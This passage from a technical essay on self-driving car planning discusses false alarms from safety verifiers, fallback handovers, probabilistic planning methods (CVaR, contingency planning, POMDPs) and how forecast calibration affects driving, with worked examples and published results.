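$$P(\text{danger} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.95 \times 0.00001}{0.95 \times 0.00001 + 0.01 \times 0.99999} \approx 0.00095$$

If 100 of 10 million decisions are dangerous, a detector that catches 95 of them and raises a false alarm on 1 in 100 safe decisions will raise about 100,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in 1,000 will be correct. A car that makes ten decisions a second would have a false alarm every ten seconds on average. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000.

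Real detectors can be much worse than the one in this example. When set to catch 95 per cent of collisions, the Redoubt detector raised an alarm in 58 per cent of collision-free cases. If the same rates applied to individual decisions, only about one alarm in 61,000 would be correct.

Engineers could require three alarms in a row before triggering the fallback. This would reduce the rate of false alarms from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million if they were independent, but they are unlikely to be, because an unusual lorry still looks unusual a tenth of a second later. Waiting also uses up time that the fallback may need.

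A verifier can have the same problem, though Mosaic's was selective. It triggered an emergency stop in 197 time steps, and there were 24 fewer collisions with it than without it. It may have prevented some of those collisions by rejecting only one of the two proposals. However, the Val14 scenarios overrepresent difficult situations, so on ordinary roads there would be fewer real dangers for each false alarm.

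The harm from a false alarm depends on the fallback. Passengers may not notice a switch to another competent planner, but a car that brakes hard may be hit from behind. The robotaxi company Cruise recalled its software over unexpected braking when vehicles or cyclists approached quickly from behind. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists possible causes, including wrong predictions of the approaching vehicle's or cyclist's path and mistaken reactions to a perceived risk ahead. Cruise identified eight collisions over more than two years that might be related. It disagreed with the regulator's conclusion, and had presented data showing that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers.

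### Abrupt handovers

Switching between planners can be dangerous even if both drive well. If the switch happens halfway through a lane change, for example, the fallback may steer back to the old lane when the learned planner would have continued into the new one.

Sha and colleagues had already warned that a new controller could behave erratically at first if it took over without information about the system's current state. In their procedure for planned upgrades, the new controller first runs alongside the old one. The software monitors the new controller's output and switches to it only once the output has settled. A car has no time for this in an emergency, so its fallback planner has to run continuously, which takes computing power even when the fallback isn't needed. Mosaic averaged 2.0 seconds of computation per scenario, compared with 1.7 for FlowDrive alone and 1.4 for PDM-Closed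 alone.

SafetyNet reduces the jump by choosing the acceptable fallback trajectory closest to the one it rejected. RuleFuser changes its probabilities gradually, but its choice of trajectory can still change suddenly. In the example with 100 rule votes, the decision flips from yielding to going when the network's evidence rises above 75 votes. If the evidence hovers around 75 votes, the car could alternate between yielding and going.

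Engineers can prevent such flickering by requiring confidence to rise well above the threshold before the learned planner regains control, but the fallback then drives for longer. Switching can also make the driving worse without causing danger. In four of the 14 scenario types in Val14, Mosaic scored up to 2.4 points below the better of its two planners because it occasionally switched to the weaker one.

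### When the fallback is the danger

Switching to a fallback improves safety only if the fallback does better than the learned planner in the scene that triggered the switch. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) tested this by replacing the planner in UniAD, an end-to-end model from 2023, with sixteen textbook planners. All of them used UniAD's own imperfect perception in a photorealistic simulator. Nine scored higher than the learned planner and seven lower. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8, although a newer learned model reached 44.9.

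The learned planner hit another car in 182 runs, and the best textbook planner completed the route in 31 of these, or 17 per cent. The textbook planner did especially well with stationary and oncoming cars, but it brought no overall improvement with cars that steered straight at it. In one such scene, the learned planner accelerated away, but the textbook planner drove more slowly and was hit, so switching to it would have caused a crash.

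The seven collisions with trees and fences in Janssen and colleagues' tests happened for a different reason. In all seven, which occurred at the same junction, the fallback planned a turn away from the other vehicle that was too sharp for the car to follow, so the car drifted out of its lane. Mosaic's emergency stop brakes in a straight line, so it could also take the car out of its lane on a bend. As the last resort, the stop doesn't have to pass the verifier.

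The most serious example occurred in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when a human driver hit a pedestrian, who landed in front of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard but still hit the person before stopping. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software misclassified the crash as a side collision. It then followed a procedure for reducing risk after a crash and tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging the person forward. Staying still would have been safer, and Cruise changed the software so that the car would do so in the same circumstances. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, so ordinary test driving would probably not have revealed the problem.

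One response is to fit the fallback to the scene. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes FORTRESS, a method for mobile robots that uses large pretrained models to help generate fallbacks in unfamiliar situations. FORTRESS accepts only fallbacks that avoid known failure states, but this check does not protect against failures nobody has thought of.

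Another approach is to check the fallback as strictly as the planner it replaces. The original Simplex design required engineers to prove in advance that the simple controller was safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed that checks during operation can replace that proof. In one case study, neural networks controlling groups of F-16 aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the checks provably prevented collisions. A car could similarly prepare and test an escape manoeuvre while its current trajectory is still safe, as in fail-safe planning with reachability analysis. But if the software has misread the scene, as Cruise's had, the check relies on the same mistake.

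## Planning over probabilities instead of fixed margins

Verifiers and fallbacks act on an existing plan. A planner can also use probabilities while choosing a plan, by weighing how likely each outcome is, how bad it would be and what information the car will have a moment later. The best argument for replacing fixed margins is that they leave out most of this.

### Rules as costs

The simplest planner of this kind picks the trajectory $\tau$ with the lowest expected cost:

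$$\tau^* = \arg\min_\tau \sum_s p(s)\, C(\tau, s)$$

Here $s$ runs over the possible futures, and $C(\tau, s)$ is the cost of following $\tau$ if $s$ happens. McAllister and colleagues proposed this decision rule in 2017, with utilities instead of costs.

Hand-written rules can reappear in this formula as numbers. Suppose going ahead has a probability $p$ of causing a collision, which carries a penalty $C$, while slowing down always incurs a penalty $D$. The planner goes ahead if $pC < D$, or equivalently if $p < D/C$. In the earlier junction example, $D/C$ was one in a thousand. If the penalty for a collision is a billion times the penalty for slowing down, the planner behaves almost as though a rule prohibited the risk. An infinite penalty would rule out every trajectory with any chance of a collision. Realistic forecasts almost never put that chance at exactly zero, so the car would not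 move.

The other way to write the rule is as a chance constraint. The planner discards every trajectory whose probability of collision exceeds $\varepsilon$, then picks the best-scoring one from the rest. With $\varepsilon$ close to zero, the constraint is again a hard rule, and when applied to a single following distance, it gives the margin that widens with uncertainty.

If the cost of slowing rises fivefold, the expected-cost planner accepts five times the risk of a collision, but the chance constraint allows no more than before. The planner's flexibility is useful when the cost is higher because a lorry is close behind, but harder to defend when it is higher because the passenger is late for a train.

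A low limit on the risk of each decision can also allow a high risk over a whole journey. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 36,000 an hour. If each one carried the full permitted risk of one in a million, the total could reach 3.6 per cent per hour. Engineers therefore need very small limits, but a limit that is too small may leave the car with no permitted action. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) addresses this by partly replacing the hard rule with a penalty. The controller may exceed zero risk at a given step, up to a cap, but is penalised for the excess.

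### Conditional value at risk

Expected cost can hide a rare disaster behind many good outcomes. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over only the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5 per cent. In the following example with invented costs, a pedestrian is standing near the road:

| | Stays put (90%) | Steps to the kerb (8%) | Runs out (2%) | Expected cost | CVaR, worst 5% | Worst case |
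|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold speed | 0 | 5 | 100 | **2.4** | 43 | 100 |
| Slow slightly | 2 | 4 | 20 | 2.5 | **10.4** | 20 |
| Stop | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 | **15** |

The lowest number in each of the last three columns is in bold. The planner holds its speed if it minimises expected cost, slows slightly if it minimises CVaR, and stops if it minimises the worst case.

If the car holds its speed, the worst 5 per cent consists of the 2 per cent in which the pedestrian runs out and another 3 per cent in which the pedestrian steps to the kerb. The CVaR is therefore (2 × 100 + 3 × 5) / 5 = 43. In general, for a cost $Z$ and a tail of size $\delta$,

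$$\text{CVaR}_\delta(Z) = \text{VaR}_\delta(Z) + \frac{1}{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\ Z - \text{VaR}_\delta(Z))\big]$$

where the value at risk, $\text{VaR}_\delta(Z)$, is the lowest cost that $Z$ has at most a probability $\delta$ of exceeding. In the example it is 5.

Engineers can move the planner between average-case and worst-case planning by changing $\delta$. When $\delta$ is 100 per cent, CVaR equals the expected cost, and as $\delta$ shrinks to zero, CVaR approaches the worst case. *World Models as Adversaries* (2026), which uses CVaR to train planners against difficult traffic, shows that if the worst outcome has a probability $p$ smaller than $\delta$, its weight rises from $p$ to $p/\delta$. In the table, the pedestrian who runs out has a weight of 40 per cent in the CVaR, compared with 2 per cent in the expected cost.

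CVaR can also replace a chance constraint. Under a plain chance constraint, missing a required distance by 10 centimetres counts the same as missing it by 10 metres. *Bridging Predictive Uncertainty and Safe Action* (2026) describes a learned planner that samples many futures, measures how far the car falls short of a required distance in each, and penalises the average of the largest shortfalls. This discourages both frequent and severe violations. The planner still uses a required distance, but as part of a penalty instead of a constraint.

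CVaR depends on the tail of the distribution, which is the hardest part to estimate. If a planner samples 100 futures, the worst 5 per cent is only five samples, and an event with a probability of one in a thousand will be missing from all 100 about nine times in ten. *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection* (2026) therefore adds a conformal step that uses previously observed outcomes to correct the CVaR computed during planning, and does not treat the uncorrected figure as a safety certificate.

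### Contingency planning

The planner described so far commits to one trajectory for every possible future. A real car replans many times a second and will soon have more information. In contingency planning, the planner prepares a different continuation for each possible future, but all the continuations share the same first part because the car cannot yet distinguish between the futures. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with reactive planning, in which the car switches to a fallback only after detecting danger.

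Suppose a car is travelling at 12 m/s and can brake at 6 m/s². A pedestrian is standing at the kerb, and in half a second the car will be able to detect whether the pedestrian is stepping out. The car needs 12²/(2 × 6) = 12 metres to stop, and it covers 6 metres in that half-second.

If the pedestrian is 30 metres ahead, the car can hold its speed, because it will have 24 metres left when it learns the answer and needs only 12 to stop. If the pedestrian is 15 metres ahead, the car must slow at once. If it held its speed, it would have only 9 metres left when it learned the answer, and it would hit the pedestrian at 6 m/s.

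However, the car does not have to brake fully. Braking at 3 m/s² for half a second slows it to 10.5 m/s and leaves 9.4 metres, and it needs 9.2 metres to stop. If the pedestrian stays on the pavement, the car can speed up again and has lost very little time.

What a fixed rule would do depends on how engineers wrote it:

| | Pedestrian at 30 metres | Pedestrian at 15 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency plan | Hold speed | Brake at 3 m/s² for half a second, then decide |
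| Rule: plan to stop for anyone who might cross | Brake at 2.4 m/s² | Brake at 4.8 m/s² |
| Rule: brake only when someone steps out | Hold speed | Hold speed, and hit anyone who steps out |
| Rule: always be able to stop after a half-second delay | Hold speed | Brake |

The last rule does nearly as well as the contingency plan because its designers had already done the same calculation. The plan is better when the situation differs from the one they assumed. If a parked van kept the car from learning the answer for two seconds, holding its speed from 30 metres would leave it 6 metres to stop. A contingency planner given that delay would slow the car immediately, but a rule designed for a half-second delay would not.

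*Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space* (Phiquepal and Toussaint, 2026) tested this idea in simulated streets where pedestrians might cross. The planner minimises expected cost, so probable futures influence the driving most. But the car must also be able to stop in every future the planner considers, however improbable. In one scene with three pedestrians, each with a 15 per cent chance of crossing, the road had a 61 per cent chance of being clear. The planner braked only moderately but could still stop for any of the three.

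They compared it with a planner that prepared to stop for every undecided pedestrian and with an ideal one that knew in advance who would cross. The average speeds over half an hour of simulated driving, in m/s, were:

| Pedestrians per km | Share who cross | Assumes all will cross | Contingency planner | Knows who will cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 7.8 | 10.7 | 12.6 |
| 80 | 1% | 5.0 | 8.6 | 12.4 |
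| 80 | 5% | 4.3 | 7.1 | 9.9 |
| 80 | 25% | 2.9 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

The contingency planner was 37 per cent faster than the worst-case planner in the first row and 72 per cent faster in the second, while keeping the ability to stop. This is strong evidence that probabilities can reduce unnecessary caution, but not that they can replace the rule. Being able to stop before anyone who might cross is still a hard constraint in the planner, and the probabilities affect only how it drives within that constraint.

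The method also needs a short list of futures. It took about 20 milliseconds with five branches, but each separate yes-or-no question doubles the number of branches, so ten questions would produce 1,024. Branching repeatedly over time causes similar growth. If other drivers could react in three ways at each of ten steps, there would be 59,049 futures. *GNN-Accelerated Mixed-Integer Dual MPC for Interactive Driving* (2026) keeps the number manageable by branching only in the first few steps and following a single continuation from each branch after that. *CoPlanner* (2025) uses a learned diffusion model to generate several futures that share a short first segment, then averages a plan's scores across them. All the futures count equally, so good scores in the others can still offset a bad score in a dangerous one.

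A branch protects the car only if a person or a model has included it in the plan. Zheng and colleagues describe contingencies as "known unknowns", events that engineers can describe in advance without knowing when they will happen. The planner must also decide when to treat an uncertain event as certain. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a cut-in whose probability passes 95 per cent, and note that this test is only as reliable as the calibration of the estimate. If the predictor is overconfident, the planner could drop a branch that the car is about to need.

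### Planning for hidden road users

The same approach can deal with people and vehicles the car cannot see. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) cites three collisions between October 2023 and April 2024 in which Waymo vehicles collided with a car hidden by a bus, a cyclist hidden by a delivery truck, and a turning car hidden by an SUV. The injuries were minor, and the reports Waymo filed did not assign blame.

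Their planner considers an optimistic future, in which visible road users follow their forecasts and nobody emerges from the hidden area. It also uses reachability analysis to track the set of positions that a hidden but law-abiding road user could occupy, and keeps a fail-safe plan ready. As the car moves and observes that a stretch of road is empty, the planner removes positions from that set.

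Nyberg and colleagues also argue that a planner should take its verifier into account. In the pedestrian example, a planner that didn't do this might hold 12 m/s until only 12 metres remained, and the verifier would have to brake as hard as possible. A planner that did could slow gently beforehand. Planning ahead improves the ride, but the safety guarantee still comes from worst-case limits on what other road users can do.

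### Beliefs and blind corners

The general framework for planning with incomplete information is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The planner does not know the true state $s$ of the traffic, so it keeps a belief $b(s)$, a probability for each possible state. After taking action $a$ and receiving observation $o$, it updates the belief with Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s', a)\sum_s P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

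Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a car is hidden around a corner, and that any such car is equally likely to be anywhere along the hidden stretch. If the self-driving car edges forward and sees that half of the stretch is empty, the probability of a hidden car falls to 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3 per cent.

The planner then chooses the action with the lowest cost now plus the lowest expected cost later:

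$$V(b) = \min_a \Big[\, C(b,a) + \gamma \sum_o P(o \mid b,a)\, V(b'_{a,o}) \Big]$$

Here $C(b,a)$ is the expected immediate cost, $b'_{a,o}$ is the updated belief, and $\gamma$, slightly below one, gives less weight to later costs. Because the formula includes what the car might observe, an action can be worth taking just for the information it provides.

For example, suppose there is a 0.1 probability that a car is hidden around the corner, and the planner assigns a penalty of 1,000 to a collision, 3 to edging forward until the whole road is visible, and 10 to letting another car pass. Pulling out immediately has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, compared with 3 + 0.1 × 10 = 4 for edging forward and then deciding. The cautious behaviour follows from the penalties and the probability of a hidden car, so nobody has to write a rule about blind corners. Researchers have built similar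 driving planners. *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions* (2026) reports that Hubmann and colleagues included possible hidden vehicles and future visibility in a POMDP planner, and that Gilhuly and colleagues optimised trajectories for both safety and information.

This is the strongest version of the case against fixed margins, but solving the equation exactly takes far too long. A planner with nine actions and ten possible observations has 90 branches at each step, or about 66 million after four steps. Real sensors can produce far more than ten observations. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (2026) gives the example of a car looking at a traffic light. A standard POMDP needs the probability of every possible camera image for each colour of the light, including images with rain, glare or something in the way. Nobody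 can specify all those probabilities, so practical systems use a neural network to turn images into beliefs and depend on the network being well calibrated.

A common approximation, QMDP, assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the first action. *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses it to divide the problem into separate sampled futures, which an ordinary processor can search in parallel. The planner built search trees 227 to 1,073 times faster than an earlier planner, and in one example it considered more than 10,000 futures and responded within 14 milliseconds. It also outperformed leading learned planners on the nuPlan benchmark. The search still uses hand-written rules, with the car following the Intelligent Driver Model and an explicit test deciding whether a lane change is acceptable.

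The approximation removes one of the main advantages of a POMDP, which is that it can choose actions in order to gain information. A planner that assumes all uncertainty will disappear after one step gives no value to actions that would reduce it. At the blind corner, suppose that waiting one step has a cost of 1. A QMDP planner calculates the total cost of waiting as 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2, which is less than the 4 for edging forward, because it assumes that after one step it will know what is around the corner without having moved. One step later it still cannot see, so it makes the same calculation and waits again. Phiquepal and Toussaint use a similar assumption in their driving planner and acknowledge that it cannot plan actions to gain information.

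### HyPlan

*HyPlan* (Pfaffmann, Klusch and Steinmetz, 2025) keeps uncertainty in the planning problem and uses a neural network to shorten the POMDP search. A learned predictor forecasts where other road users will go, and a conventional path planner uses the forecasts to choose the steering. The POMDP planner then decides whether to accelerate, slow down or keep the same speed.

To make this decision, it builds a tree of possible actions and observations. For each belief in the tree, it keeps a lower and an upper bound on how well the drive could turn out, and it stops exploring a branch when the two are close together. In HyPlan, a network trained by reinforcement learning supplies the upper bound. The software uses dropout sampling with ten runs and converts the spread into a calibrated confidence $\varphi$ between 0 and 1. The lower bound is

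$$L(b) = (1-\varphi)\,L_0(b) + \varphi\,U(b)$$

where $U$ is the network's estimate and $L_0$ is a simple hand-designed bound based on when a collision would happen. A confident network moves the lower bound towards the upper one, so the search ends early. An unsure network makes the planner keep searching.

Pfaffmann and colleagues tested HyPlan in the CARLA simulator on nine types of dangerous pedestrian crossing taken from a German accident study, with about 23,000 scenes in the full benchmark. Some of the results were:

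| Planner | Crashes | Near misses | Time to goal | Computing time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POMDP search alone | 18.4% | 18.9% | 16.9 s | 251 ms |
| LEADER, a POMDP search with learned guidance | 12.6% | 16.7% | 16.7 s | 267 ms |
| Learned planner alone | 14.6% | 10.2% | 12.7 s | 33 ms |
| HyPlan | 12.4% | 8.0% | 20.0 s | 161 ms |

HyPlan had the fewest crashes and near misses, but its crash rate was only 0.3 percentage points lower than LEADER's. It was also the slowest to reach the goal, taking 57 per cent longer than the learned planner. Some of its safety may therefore come from driving more slowly, which a simple speed rule could also achieve. The comparison did not include a learned planner with a rule layer, so it does not settle which approach is better. The scenes are deliberately dangerous, so the crash rates are high and do not predict performance on ordinary roads.

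Tests that removed parts of HyPlan showed that its safety depends on calibration. Without the calibration step, the network was overconfident and the planner ended its searches too soon. This version was the fastest to compute but the least safe. The safest version kept the calibration and did not cut searches short, but it was the slowest. Even the full system takes 161 milliseconds per step, during which a car at 12 m/s travels almost 2 metres.

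HyPlan expresses its safety requirements as large penalties for collisions and near misses, and it has no verifier. The penalties influence both the search and the network's training.

### Uncertainty in a learned map

*SUPER-AD* adds uncertainty estimates to an end-to-end driving model that uses only cameras. The model draws a top-down map of the surroundings and estimates how likely each pixel is to be drivable. It predicts a mean and a spread for each class of surface instead of a single score, then samples from them many times and averages the resulting probabilities. Glare or a blocked view should increase the spread and so move the average away from certainty.

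For a pixel with probability $p$ of being drivable, the model calculates the entropy $H$, which is 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1 and reaches 1 when $p$ is one half. The safety score is

$$S = p\,(1-H) + 0.5\,H$$

A pixel that is 95 per cent likely to be drivable scores 0.82, while one that is 70 per cent likely scores 0.52. The model scores each candidate trajectory by its lowest-scoring pixel and combines this with the planner's rating of the trajectory. The formula changes how strongly a doubtful pixel counts against a trajectory that the planner otherwise rates highly, but it keeps the order of pixels from least to most safe, since $H$ depends only on $p$.

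The formula can also make a bad pixel look better. One that is only 30 per cent likely to be drivable scores 0.48, almost the same as a pixel about which the model has no information. As protection, a separate hard rule discards any trajectory that crosses pixels the software classes as non-drivable. Training adds another rule, which penalises the planner for straying from the lane centre where the human driver followed it. This keeps the planner from leaving its lane just to avoid uncertain areas.

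On a set of difficult and safety-critical scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark, the results were:

| Version | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Map without uncertainty or lane penalty | 66.6 |
| Lane penalty only | 67.8 |
| Uncertainty only | 69.2 |
| Both | 69.7 |

Uncertainty contributed more than the lane penalty. The full system also beat DiffusionDrive, which uses cameras and lidar and scored 66.2, but only by 84.3 to 84.0 on the whole test set. In the difficult scenes, about 16 per cent of the full system's trajectories still left the drivable area. In NAVSIM, other road users do not respond to the car, so these figures do not show how the planner would cope with the consequences of its own decisions. *SUPER-AD* estimates only aleatoric uncertainty, so it could confidently misjudge a surface that was missing from its training data.

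### A full-size vehicle off the road

The most direct attempt to replace rules with learned uncertainty comes from off-road driving. *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-size off-road vehicle that had to reach GPS waypoints without a map. Earlier versions of the vehicle's software used many hand-written speed limits based on how close or dense the hazards were. These limits were difficult to tune, worked poorly in new places and made the vehicle too cautious, partly because they took little account of whether a hazard such as a tree was in front of the vehicle or beside it, where it is less of a problem.

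The new software uses a model that combines physics equations with neural networks to predict the vehicle's position, heading and speed over the next five seconds, along with the likely error in each. The planner tries about 18,000 sequences of steering, throttle and braking. At each time step, it calculates a penalty for the predicted state and for eight other states spread around it, then uses the highest of the nine. This is conditional value at risk (CVaR), an average over the worst outcomes, with only the single worst sample included.

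Uncertainty slows the vehicle only when it creates a risk of collision. In an open field, all nine states are harmless, so the vehicle can drive fast. Near a tree, one of them may overlap the trunk, so the planner slows the vehicle until the spread of states is narrow enough to fit past, without anyone having to specify a speed for gaps between trees.

In one run, the vehicle covered about 3.3 kilometres of fields, woods and trails at an average of 6.2 m/s. In another, it passed slowly between a tree and a ditch more than a metre deep. The earlier software had rolled the vehicle into that ditch. These demonstrations are impressive but are not a controlled comparison. Gibson and colleagues chose examples in which perception was working well, and they note that repeated runs are hard to compare because the vehicle flattens vegetation and leaves a trail. The vehicle also had no other drivers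 or pedestrians to predict.

Several rules survived:

- The planner treats ground it cannot see well enough as a lethal obstacle, so it must be able to stop before reaching it.
- It must slow down on steep slopes. As the sideways tilt increases from about 9 to 17 degrees, the speed limit falls from 6 to 2 m/s.
- A separate device overrides the software and cuts the throttle at 30 miles per hour.

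Engineers still choose how far apart to place the states around the prediction, which amounts to a margin measured in standard deviations. Reducing this margin from two standard deviations to one raised the average speed on a 1.9-kilometre trail from 9.5 to 10.8 m/s. It also raised the share of time the speed limiter intervened from 0.4 to 4.6 per cent.

The systems tested here thus keep rules in different places:

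| System | While choosing a trajectory | In training | After the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phiquepal and Toussaint | Must be able to stop for every listed pedestrian | No learned planner | None |
| HyPlan | Penalties for collisions and near misses | The same penalties | None |
| *SUPER-AD* | Discards trajectories that cross non-drivable pixels | Lane-following penalty | None |
| Off-road vehicle | Unseen ground is lethal, with speed limits on slopes | No safety rule | Separate speed limiter |

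HyPlan comes closest to supporting the narrow claim that a car can drive without a rule layer, but it has been tested only in simulation. The off-road vehicle, which drove in the real world, kept the most explicit limits.

### The freezing problem

A planner that accounts for uncertainty can stop a robot from moving at all, which robotics researchers call the freezing robot problem. In its original form, a robot in a crowd stops because its planner rates every path ahead as unsafe. *Human Robot Pacing Mismatch* (2024) argues for a wider definition that includes a self-driving car creeping across a junction. It cites one experiment in which a robot's performance became three times worse at crowd densities between 0.2 and 0.55 people per square metre, and another in which the robot did not stop completely until the density reached 0.55.

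The cause is often that uncertainty grows over time. Suppose a car 2 metres wide has to pass between two pedestrians standing 7 metres apart, which leaves 2.5 metres on each side. The standard deviation of each pedestrian's predicted sideways position is half a metre after one second and grows by half a metre every second. The planner requires 99 per cent confidence of avoiding each pedestrian, which means a margin of 2.33 standard deviations.

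At 12 m/s, the car reaches the pedestrians 12 metres ahead in one second, so the margin is 1.2 metres and the car fits. At 4 m/s it takes three seconds, the margin is 3.5 metres and the planner rejects the path. Slowing down, which is usually the cautious choice, has made the forecast too uncertain to use. If the planner responds by slowing further, the margin grows again and the car stops.

The mistake is to ignore that the car will keep watching the pedestrians and that its forecast will become more precise as it approaches. Contingency planning accounts for this by letting the car approach while keeping the option of stopping. Gibson and colleagues met a similar problem with the uncertainty in their own vehicle's movement. Their forecasts did not include the steering corrections the vehicle would make, and after five seconds they became so wide that the vehicle could not have driven fast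 or passed through narrow gaps. The team reduced the predicted spread with hand-tuned numbers, which they describe as a heuristic and not a true estimate. This made the planner usable, but its margins again depended partly on the engineers' judgement.

Another remedy is to accept more risk when the vehicle is stuck. *TravSUITE* (2026) describes an off-road planner that uses CVaR and gradually raises its risk tolerance at low speed and lowers it at high speed. This makes sense when the vehicle is facing a bush it could probably drive through. On a street, a car may be moving slowly because a crowd is crossing in front of it, and raising its risk tolerance would be the wrong response.

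Better forecasts do not fully solve the problem either. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) cites earlier work showing that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where each person will go, because its planner does not account for people making room. Human drivers rely on this cooperation when they merge into a queue of cars. To use it, a planner must predict how others will respond to each of its actions. The contingency planner of Phiquepal and Toussaint does not do this, and assumes, for example, that a pedestrian's intention to cross does not depend on whether the car slows down. Modelling such responses would let the car move through denser traffic, but if the model overestimates how readily others give way, the car may pull out in front of someone who does not yield.

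## What happens to the plan when the probabilities are wrong

Errors in a forecast carry over into the plan. If the forecast is too confident, the car passes too close to other road users. If it is too uncertain, the car may stop unnecessarily or, more surprisingly, accept a path it should reject. If perception has missed an object, the planner has no probability for it.

### One planner, three forecasts

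Shah and colleagues measured the effect by giving one planner three different forecasts of the surrounding traffic. Two came from learned predictors, Trajectron++ and HAICU, which share the same basic network and output a mixture of Gaussians for each road user. HAICU also takes in class probabilities, such as 60 per cent car and 40 per cent cyclist, so its forecasts can reflect uncertainty about what an object is. The third was a constant-velocity forecast whose standard deviation stayed at 14 centimetres however far ahead the forecast extended.

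The planner follows a reference route but must stay out of a keep-out region around every other vehicle. The region starts as an ellipse that contains the vehicle's centre with a chosen probability $p$:

$$(y-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (y-\mu) \le \beta, \qquad \beta = -2\ln(1-p)$$

Here $y$ is a possible position of the centre, $\mu$ is its expected position, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes the size and shape of the uncertainty. The software then enlarges the ellipse to allow for the size of both vehicles, because they would touch well before their centres met. It does this for every vehicle, every possible future in the mixture and every time step. In the longer tests, the planner looked eight seconds ahead in ten steps.

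Suppose the standard deviation is 1 metre in every direction. The 95 per cent ellipse is then a circle of radius 2.45 metres. Two cars, each 2 metres wide, touch when their centres are 2 metres apart sideways, so the planner has to keep the centres 4.45 metres apart. Lanes are often about 3.5 metres wide, so the self-driving car could not pass a car in the next lane.

The results of the eight-second tests, run in closed loop on nuPlan with traffic that reacted to the car, were:

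| | HAICU | Trajectron++ | Constant velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving score (0 to 1) | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Progress compared with the human driver | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| Time to collision | 2.5 s | 1.2 s | 1.7 s |
| Position error, best of five samples | 5.7 m | 4.7 m | 3.9 m |
| Expected calibration error | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 1.95 | 3.29 | 1,720 |
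| Entropy (lower means narrower) | 2.74 | 4.61 | −1.07 |

With a three-second horizon, the scores were much closer, at 0.72, 0.64 and 0.70.

### Better calibrated, or just narrower?

Shah and colleagues conclude that the quality of the whole predicted distribution, measured by likelihood and entropy, matters more for planning than the accuracy of the predicted positions. HAICU had the largest position error but the best score. They describe its forecasts as better calibrated and credit the way it carries uncertainty forward from perception.

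The results support only part of this. nuPlan supplies no class probabilities, so HAICU had no class uncertainty to pass on. Any advantage must have come from its training, which used a different dataset. The two learned predictors, HAICU and Trajectron++, also had the same calibration error. The constant-velocity forecast had by far the worst likelihood, because vehicles often ended up many standard deviations from where it placed them. Yet it scored 0.17 better than Trajectron++ and only 0.07 worse than HAICU, with a standard error of 0.04 on each score.

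The constant-velocity forecast effectively gives the planner a fixed margin. At 95 per cent coverage, the keep-out region is the vehicles' own size plus about 35 centimetres. This simple rule did better than one of the two learned estimates of uncertainty.

The claim therefore rests on the likelihood and entropy of two models, and the entropy suggests a simpler explanation. A Gaussian with the same spread $\sigma$ in both directions has entropy $\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, so the table's figures correspond to typical standard deviations of about 0.95 metres for HAICU and 2.4 metres for Trajectron++. At 95 per cent coverage, the ellipses around other vehicles would have a radius of about 2.3 metres with HAICU and 6 metres with Trajectron++. The planner may have scored badly with Trajectron++ simply because the larger ellipses left it too little room to drive.

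A second experiment helps to test this. Shah and colleagues multiplied the covariances by factors from a quarter to five before passing them to the planner, which left the predicted positions unchanged but altered the size of the regions. The driving scores were:

| Covariance multiplied by | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAICU | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
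| Trajectron++ | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Cutting Trajectron++'s covariance to a quarter halved its standard deviation to about 1.2 metres, close to HAICU's unscaled value, but raised its score only to 0.58. The width of the distribution therefore does not fully explain the gap, and Trajectron++ was probably also putting its probability in the wrong places. In one recorded scene, HAICU predicted that a car behind might turn right, but Trajectron++ missed this possibility. This comparison is the best evidence that the shape of the distribution matters.

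Other parts of their interpretation are weaker. They say that Trajectron++, unlike HAICU, responds erratically to scaling, but Trajectron++'s score falls almost steadily as the regions grow. They also give HAICU's unscaled score as 0.73 here and 0.79 in the main test, and don't explain the difference, which is larger than the gain from 0.73 to 0.77. The safest conclusion is that making the regions much too large worsens the driving.

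Tuning covariances to a driving score that rewards progress can favour overconfident forecasts, especially if the planner adds its own caution. In the experiment, shrinking HAICU's covariances to a third of their original size gave the best score. Shah and colleagues take this as a sign that HAICU's forecasts are too cautious. That may be true, but the average time to collision also fell from 3.2 to 2.4 seconds, although these figures are noisy.

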